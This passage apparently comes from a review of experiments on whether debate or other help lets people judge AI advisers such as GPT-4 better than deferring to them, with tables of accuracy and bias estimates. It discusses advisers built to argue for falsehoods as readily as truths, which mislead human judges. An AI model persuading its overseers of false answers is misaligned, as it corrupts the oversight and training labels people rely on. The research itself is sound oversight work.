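People who weigh evidence correctly should on average lose confidence in wrong answers as they learn more. In this example, the person's confidence rises to 81% in 70% of the cases where the AI is wrong but drops to zero in the other 30%, so it averages 57%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing wrong, or noticed supporting evidence more readily than opposing evidence. But GPT-4 was wrong on only twelve questions, and the sources people found for those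 may have been unusually misleading.

#### Earlier evidence from conversations with an AI

Recchia and colleagues had previously tried a simpler experiment with 192 people and the older GPT-3.5. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, significantly more often than people who could chat with it freely (69%). Others also saw AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate, and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the AI alone. Showing people both sides may have limited the harm from consulting the AI, but it didn't make them more accurate than the AI alone.

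These results seem to conflict with an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and people did best when they sent none.

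Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. This strategy can score well even if the person never catches an error by the AI. For example, if a person knows 40% of the answers and the AI gets 70% of the others right, together they score 82%. On questions so hard that the person knows none of the answers, they only repeat the AI's answers.

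The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in a second task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. But Recchia and colleagues would expect that, since few participants could have known those answers without the AI.

### How often the adviser is wrong

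Debate did better by roughly ten percentage points in all the studies where the adviser was wrong about half the time, but studies where the adviser was usually right found little or no benefit from the extra help.

| Study | Adviser's accuracy | People with the adviser | People with debate or other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | About 50% | 74% | 84% (debate) |
| Khan and colleagues | 50% | 78% | 88% (debate) |
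| Rahman and colleagues | About 50% | 60% | 70% (debate) |
| Carro and colleagues | About 50% | 49% | 58% (debate) |
| Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 69% | 73% (arguments for both sides) |
| Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 | 75% | 74% | 73% (research questions) |

The type of help differed, as did the adviser. Recchia and colleagues tested much simpler methods than a full debate, and say their results provide little evidence about whether better methods would work.

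The adviser's accuracy determines how accurate people can be by simply deferring. If the adviser is wrong half the time, deferring gives 50% accuracy, and anyone who does better must be able to tell good arguments from bad ones. Michael and colleagues chose such an adviser as a worst case of RLHF, in which the AI argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths. In open consultancy, the adviser picks the answer it defends, as GPT-4 did for Recchia and colleagues. If such an adviser is right 75% of the time, a method has to produce more than 75% accuracy to be better than deferring.

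In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, slightly above the 70% they achieved with debate. The true figure might be lower, because an adviser that picks its own side will tend to be wrong on questions where the wrong answer is convincing, or higher, because people would learn to trust a better adviser.

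Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model as the adviser in which any method of this kind had beaten open consultancy. Carro and colleagues' study isn't such a test, because they assigned the adviser a side instead of letting it choose.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for a developer who wants to train the AI adviser. If the AI is right 90% of the time and raters always agree with it, 90% of the labels will be correct, but they will only repeat the AI's own answers. The developer needs to measure how often raters are right on the other 10%. A method could do better than deference on those questions but lower overall accuracy by making raters doubt some of the AI's right answers.

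### Whether help reduces a bias or only the number of errors

None of these studies measured a specific bias, such as a preference for long or fluent answers, on matched pairs with and without help, so it is unknown whether help reduces g (the effect of the cue) or only raises q (the advantage of the right answer).

The closest thing to a measurement of g without help comes from Rahman and colleagues, who randomly assigned which answer the adviser supported. If the adviser's support counts as a cue, accuracies of 84% and 37% give a q of 0.57 and a g of 1.08, so the adviser influenced people's answers more than the truth did. But an adviser supplies evidence as well as an opinion, so people should sometimes follow the advice. Debate removes this cue by giving both answers an advocate, but that doesn't show what happens to a bias the judge already has.

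Carro and colleagues' results can be used to estimate that, with the person's general belief as the cue:

| Help | Stage | Correct with a true general belief | Correct with a false general belief | q | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Before | 62% | 20% | −0.45 | 0.93 |
| Debate | After | 70% | 44% | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Single adviser | Before | 60% | 38% | −0.04 | 0.47 |
| Single adviser | After | 58% | 34% | −0.16 | 0.49 |

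Debate seems to have both weakened the effect of the false belief and made the truth easier to recognise, while the adviser did neither. But each g has a margin of error of about ±0.45, so the fall from 0.93 to 0.54 could be chance, and g after the debate was about the same as in the group with an adviser. The comparison is also between different people, whose beliefs were not assigned. Those who doubted that supersonic aircraft existed may have known less about aviation, which would lower their accuracy even if the belief had no effect.

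A correct verdict doesn't prove that a judge has understood the mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most studies check only whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether they found the real error. Their test questions include arguments that correctly call a computer program faulty but misidentify the fault. Most debate experiments would count a judge persuaded by such an argument as a success, though the same reasoning could easily fail on the next program.
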